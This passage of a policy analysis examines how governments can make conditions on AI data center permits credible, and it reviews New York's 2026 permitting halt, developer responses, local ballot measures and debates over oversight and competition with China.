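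They suggest that a company first publish who can stop a model, then sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it, and eventually come under a law that makes the arrangement permanent. They want each company to name the person responsible, give a date and a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. The last requirement would also be useful for public authorities, because a county that has never halted a project has given developers little evidence that it would.

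### Remedies for weak commitment

A condition is easier to believe if the authority would find it difficult or expensive to abandon. The common remedies do this in different ways, and most of them would have changed the Texas pause:

| Remedy | Effect on the Texas pause | How the authority could still back out |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Abbott could not have ended it with a letter | Pass a new law, or weaken the detailed rules |
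| Automatic trigger | Permits resume when ERCOT files its final report | Redefine the trigger |
| Deposit | Little, because the state ended the pause | Return the money or reduce the amount |
| Independent decider | Someone else judges whether the audits are complete | Replace the decider |
| Approval that lapses | Permits issued early end unless TCEQ renews them | Renew without a proper review |

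**A statute** is harder to undo than a letter or an executive order. Abbott could end his pause with a letter because he had started it with one. Biden's order on federal AI sites was similarly easy to undo, and his successor revoked it after six months. A governor needs majorities in both chambers to repeal a state law, and the Texas Legislature normally meets only every second year. This also makes a bad law slow to correct.

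A law can still leave the important choices to an agency. Under Senate Bill 6, the utility commission removed the non-refundable fee from its draft rule without any change to the law. Local governments may need authority from the legislature before they can make a binding promise. Hood County, Texas, twice rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that it had no authority to pass one, according to The Texas Tribune.

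**Automatic triggers.** Stock exchanges avoid deciding in a panic by fixing their rules in advance. In the United States, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A data center rule could likewise keep permits on hold until ERCOT files a public final report. Such a trigger works best when the event is public and hard to dispute. "Lower household bills" would be a poor trigger because people would argue about what caused any change.

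A trigger can also delay sound projects along with bad ones, as it would if ERCOT's report were six months late. An authority can therefore keep the power to override its rule but require itself to publish its reasons 30 days before any override takes effect. Under that requirement, Abbott's letter of November 13 would have taken effect on December 13, three days after ERCOT was due to report.

**Deposits.** In the worked example, the developer builds unless it thinks the chance of refusal is more than one in three. If it also had to forfeit a $10 billion deposit when the authority refused, a one-in-four chance would be enough to deter it. Deposits in practice are much smaller. The first deposit in the Texas draft would have been $50 million for a 1 GW campus, which would hardly change the developer's decision.

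A charge equal to the harm works better when someone can measure the harm. If the developer had to pay $15 billion before construction, it would expect to lose $5 billion and would not build, so the authority would never be tempted to give in. This approach suits grid upgrades, which have a price, better than it suits AI risks. If the $15 billion of expected harm were a 1% chance of a $1.5 trillion disaster, a $15 billion deposit would cover only 1% of the damage.

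A state could also bind itself financially by promising to compensate a developer if it raises taxes or tightens limits that it has agreed to. This would ease the fear that Vernon described. But the contract would have to exclude compensation for refusals based on the original condition, or the state would be paying developers that fail to meet it.

**Independent deciders.** Many countries let independent central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians who promise low inflation are tempted to break the promise before an election. TCEQ lacks that independence from the governor, who designates its chair and nominates commissioners as seats open, subject to Senate confirmation. It followed Abbott's instructions first to stop and then to resume.

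An independent body that weighs costs and benefits in the usual way would still let the finished campus run, because running it gains $15 billion. It would refuse only if it gave harm more than twice the usual weight, but then it would also block useful projects. For example, a campus that yields $30 billion, costs $20 billion and does $6 billion of harm is worth $4 billion. A body that multiplied harm by 2.1 would count it as a $2.6 billion loss and refuse to let it be built.

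The body would avoid this by deciding only whether the developer has met the condition, and leaving the politicians who set it to judge whether the campus is worthwhile. It would need its own budget, secure terms of office and the power to stop the project. Politicians could still override it by changing the law, but they would have to do so in public.

An approval that lapses unless renewed helps when the authority is slow or reluctant to confront a developer. But the authority is still tempted to give in, because a finished campus is just as valuable on the renewal date. When the 12-month exemptions for xAI's turbines began to run out, Mississippi's regulators let 13 of the turbines run for longer. The US government faces a similar decision over whether to extend G42's license-free access to American chips, which is due to expire in April 2027.

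A threat to refuse renewal is more believable when refusal would still leave the owner with something valuable. Suppose that the approval for the finished campus covers only the training of new models. If the authority refuses to renew it, the owner can still run existing models for customers, which yields $20 billion and does $3 billion of harm, for a net gain of $17 billion. If training continues, the campus yields $30 billion and does $15 billion of harm, for a net gain of $15 billion. The authority would therefore be better off keeping its word, even though the developer has already spent its $20 billion.

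## Do developers wait, or build elsewhere and in other ways?

When an authority holds firm, a developer can move to another state or country, shrink the project until the rule no longer covers it, generate its own power, or buy land and equipment before the rules get stricter. New York is the best place to look for these responses because in July 2026 it became the first state to halt environmental permits for large data centers. But the evidence covers only about five months, and a campus takes years to plan and build.

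### What New York stopped

In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters that she was not considering "a flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). She signed one on July 14 as Executive Order 62.

A governor can tell state agencies what to do under the permit laws, though she can't rewrite those laws. According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, New York's Executive Order 62 requires the Department of Public Service, which staffs the state's utility regulator, to prepare a generic environmental impact statement under the state's environmental review law. Until that department submits the final statement and its findings, the Department of Environmental Conservation must hold all applications for discretionary permits, which officials are free to refuse. These can include air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits, according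 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

The halt covers building or expanding any data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 MW. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and applications that the department had found complete before July 14. It also does not affect local permits, so a developer that needs only local approvals can keep building, as Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out.

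Hochul describes the halt as lasting about a year, but the order sets no end date. Her office said the state would lift the ban once it had finalized its new standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order itself requires only the study and findings before permits resume. Permits could resume before any new limit applies to developers, or stay on hold well past July 2027 if the study runs late. The order also calls for a report on water withdrawals and asks officials to consider a fund through which data centers would pay for grid improvements, but permits don't have to wait for either.

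The legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), it would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more and create separate electricity and water rates for them. In July, Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Governor Hochul would veto the bill by the end of the year. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported that the bill was on its way to her in early December.

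### What applicants have done since

Hochul said that 30 applications were pending when she acted. Three of the better-documented plans have gone in different directions.

Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500 MW data center at STAMP, a state-backed industrial park between Buffalo and Rochester. The day after Hochul signed the order, Plug Power said it would go ahead with selling Stream its land there for $142 million, with a closing deadline in March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). The sale price is about 1.3% of the project's reported $11.2 billion cost (Investigative Post, 2026, *Data center wants subsidies of $6.4 million per job*). At that price, a developer can hold a site through a long halt and decide later whether to build.

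Stream was still pursuing the project in December, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*. The order doesn't exempt the project by name. A county development agency had taken charge of its environmental review, but Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) interprets the order as barring reviews of individual data centers for now. If that interpretation is right, Stream can do little more than buy land and negotiate.

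TeraWulf already runs a campus in New York and had planned another in Lansing, which the halt affects, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026). It has since doubled its contracted power at a site in eastern Kentucky, from 500 MW to 1 GW. That expansion may not be a response to the halt, because TeraWulf bought the site in May, when Hochul was still ruling out a moratorium, and says it is still pursuing campuses in New York. Its $19 billion lease to Anthropic is at another Kentucky site, where a contractor got the go-ahead for early work in March.

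The third company, Vulcan (formerly Greenidge), runs a power plant and bitcoin mine in the Finger Lakes. It wants to convert the mine into a data center with 200 MW more from the grid. The state had received no application for the change by late July and would not say whether the halt applied, according to Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. Vulcan can still raise money and wait in the grid queue, because neither requires an environmental permit.

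The clearest response so far is for developers to keep the New York site and wait. Early equipment orders are harder to trace than land deals because companies rarely announce them. Ordering equipment early is also less risky than buying land, since a developer can use a transformer at another site.

### Would they go to another state?

The industry expects developers to leave New York. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that the halt would probably push investment out of the state. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, made the same prediction in Higgins' *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. Digital Realty has an interest in discouraging other states from copying New York, but some supporters of moratoriums also see this risk. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to a ban by targeting neighboring states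 with weaker protections, and cites this as a reason for federal action.

Showing that a halt moved a project would require an example of a developer that gave up a site because of the halt and then built for the same customer elsewhere. TeraWulf doesn't meet that test. Moving could also delay a project longer than waiting would. The first half of TeraWulf's eastern Kentucky campus should begin drawing power in 2028 and the second half in 2029, so a New York project that started over in Kentucky today could easily lose more time than it would to the one-year halt Hochul has in mind.

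Other states may also restrict data centers. At least 15 were considering a ban or moratorium in October, according to WXXI News, and Kentucky's governor has also issued an order on data center development. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a halt or ban, and most had succeeded, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

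Whether a developer's move elsewhere defeats a condition depends on what the condition was for. If New York wants to protect a lake or its own electricity customers, it succeeds when the campus goes to a place with more water or spare power. But a condition meant to control what companies do with AI achieves nothing if the same company trains the same model in Kentucky.

### Smaller sites and private power

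A 50 MW threshold gives developers a reason to build at 49 MW. New York's order counts buildings on the same or adjoining sites together, so two 40 MW halls side by side would exceed the threshold. A developer could still spread halls across the state, but matching the 1,200 MW campus in Abilene would take 25 sites of 49 MW, each with its own land and grid connection. That might suit a company running finished models for customers, but it would be awkward for a large training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly.

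OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The article attributes the search to public opposition to data centers and says delays at the companies' gigawatt campuses have made it more urgent. It doesn't say they chose that size to stay under a legal threshold, so it is only weak evidence that developers are doing so. A small site may not escape regulation for long, since a 30 MW project falls outside Hochul's order but would be covered by the legislature's bill.

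Some developers in Texas are building their own power plants, usually fueled by gas, to reduce their dependence on the grid, Tom's Hardware reports. This works where air permits are easier to get than grid connections, and xAI went ahead in Mississippi without an air permit. In New York, building a gas plant could instead hold up a project, because the plant would need a state air permit, and those are among the permits on hold.

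Building a private power plant doesn't get a developer around a ban on data centers either. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant that would sell electricity directly to a data center next door. In November, nearly 77% of the city's voters chose to ban data centers, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

### What voters decided in November

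Upper Sandusky's vote was one of 41 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3. Complete results in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* show that voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add public hearings for large industrial projects.

Other published counts range from "nearly 40" to 50. Some date from the morning after the vote, such as the 45 in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The highest is Ballotpedia's count for all of 2026, which Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*. It includes at least 50 measures, of which 47 had been decided and 46 favored limits.

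Trackers also seem to count differently when a town votes on several questions. WOWO reports votes in 18 Ohio communities, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 21 restrictions in the state. Wilmington voted on four rezonings, and counting each one raises the total from 18 to 21.

Few of the measures were outright bans. At least six places voted to ban construction, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The most common measures capped power, typically at 25 MW. Others required voters to approve large projects or halted them temporarily, for example for 180 days. More than half of the measures came from citizens rather than officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

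A Kansas measure bans for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, so it is much harder to undo than a governor's order. Developers could stay under the limit by using a sealed cooling loop like the one Crusoe describes at Abilene, which needs far less water than that once it is full. Redesigning a project this way also reduces the harm that worried voters, whereas a developer facing a power cap may just spread the same project across more sites.

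The votes may have little effect on projects that are already approved, because many states protect vested rights. The votes could even make those projects more valuable. The National Law Review cites early market commentary that finished data centers and fully approved sites now face less new competition and may command higher rents. If so, each new limit gives developers another reason to collect approvals early, including for sites they may never use.

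### How much has opposition blocked?

*The $64 Billion Backlash* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed over two years. Only $18 billion of that was blocked. The tracker then added $98 billion for one quarter of 2025, across 20 projects. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs* gives $130 billion for the first four months of 2026, all described as blocked.

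Totals like these add up the announced cost of whole projects, many of which might never have found the money or the power. They also tend to combine projects that are gone with projects that are late or have changed shape:

| Project | What happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, four data centers in Northern Virginia | Amazon gave up after a public outcry; the land will go to housing | Cancelled at that site |
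| Stream's first plan at STAMP | Stream withdrew it after a lawsuit | Replaced by a larger plan |
| Stream's 500 MW plan at STAMP | Stream is still pursuing it | Delayed at most |
| TeraWulf in Lansing, New York | State halted permits | Delayed |
| Smartland in Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Voters banned data centers in the city | Blocked at that site |

None of these projects has clearly moved, although Amazon may well have put the same computers somewhere else.

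Stream's two plans for STAMP show how investment can be double counted. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose reservation borders the site, sued over the environmental review of the first plan in 2025, and Stream withdrew that plan. Later that year the company returned with one that would cost 60% more, according to Heaney (2025), in *The many costs of proposed data center*, which implies that the first would have cost about $7 billion. A tracker that recorded both plans as blocked or delayed would report $18 billion of stalled investment, even though only one of them would ever have been built there.

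Figures in gigawatts are no more reliable. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* says Bernstein Research estimates that opposition has stranded 38 GW. Tom's Hardware gives 38 GW as the capacity that should come online by 2027, and says more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW. At least one of them must be wrong about what the 38 GW represents.

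Many projects would be late even without opposition, so the totals can overstate its effect. In February, up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 faced possible delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The totals can also understate the effect of opposition, because they exclude projects that developers never proposed for fear of a fight. They are a reasonable guide to how often communities object, but a poor measure of how much computing the country has lost.

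### Does a halt hand ground to China?

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally supports the technology industry, told Higgins that moratoriums risk pushing investment overseas. The strongest version of this concern is that American companies could lose their lead in AI if the United States stops building and China doesn't.

That lead in computing power was large when researchers last compared the two countries in detail. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put about 75% of the capacity in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and both countries have built a great deal since March 2025, so the five-to-one ratio is rough and probably out of date.

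Even so, a national halt would change the ratio of American to Chinese capacity far more than a state halt would. If all American construction stopped for a year while China doubled its capacity, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5. Delaying Stream's 500 MW project by a year would hardly change it. The argument is therefore much stronger against the federal moratorium bill than against New York's order.

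A developer that builds a campus abroad instead of in the United States is unlikely to choose China, since export rules still restrict which chips Chinese companies can get. It might choose Abu Dhabi, where American companies can already import advanced chips without a license. The United States would lose jobs and some physical control over the computers, but an American company could still own them.

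One reply to this argument is that the supply of chips, rather than sites, limits how much computing the world has. Suppose chipmakers can fill 20 GW of data centers in a year and developers have 23 GW of sites with power. If governments refuse 2 GW of those sites, the remaining 21 GW can still hold every chip. But if developers have only 19 GW of sites with power, 1 GW of chips can't be installed even without refusals, and refusing 2 GW of sites raises that to 3 GW.

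The evidence from 2026 fits the second case better. Developers are short of power and grid equipment, and OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for 20 MW sites, which they would hardly do if large sites with power were easy to find. Refusing a site that already has power therefore probably reduces the computing available, at least until another is ready, while refusing one of the many sites still waiting for power has a much smaller effect.

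Whether sites or chips are the limit matters just as much to people who want to slow AI down. A halt on construction can reduce the total amount built only if sites are scarce, which is also when it would most set the country back in a race with China. If chips are the limit, a halt does neither and mainly affects which town gets the data center.

### Oversight or a halt?

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that governments should concentrate on holding companies accountable. New York's order, for example, stops new permits but sets no new limits for the more than 130 data centers already running in the state.

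An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that data centers are already heavily regulated, citing federal environmental law and the special electricity rates that at least 18 states have created for very large customers.

Supporters of moratoriums answer that the existing rules aren't working. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that backed the legislature's bill, said that data centers pollute the air, use huge amounts of fresh water and raise bills while doing little for working people. A group of House Democrats made similar complaints on November 17 when they called for a national halt (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Hochul gives a more specific reason in her order, which says that the state's rules are not ready for this much demand and that utilities may build for customers who never arrive.

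Supporters of a halt have a good point that it gives officials time to write the rules before construction. Oversight that begins later faces the difficulty of reversing a finished project. The best American example is AEP Ohio's halt on new data center connections, which AI Now also cites. It lasted about two years and ended once regulators had approved the minimum-bill tariff.

Ohio's halt had a narrow purpose, to decide who pays for grid capacity, and it ended with a rule that binds every new customer. New York is studying energy, water, air, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and its halt can end with a report. Hochul could make it more like Ohio's by keeping permits on hold until the utility regulator adopts rules on who pays for grid upgrades. Without a deadline, though, New York's developers might also have to wait two years.
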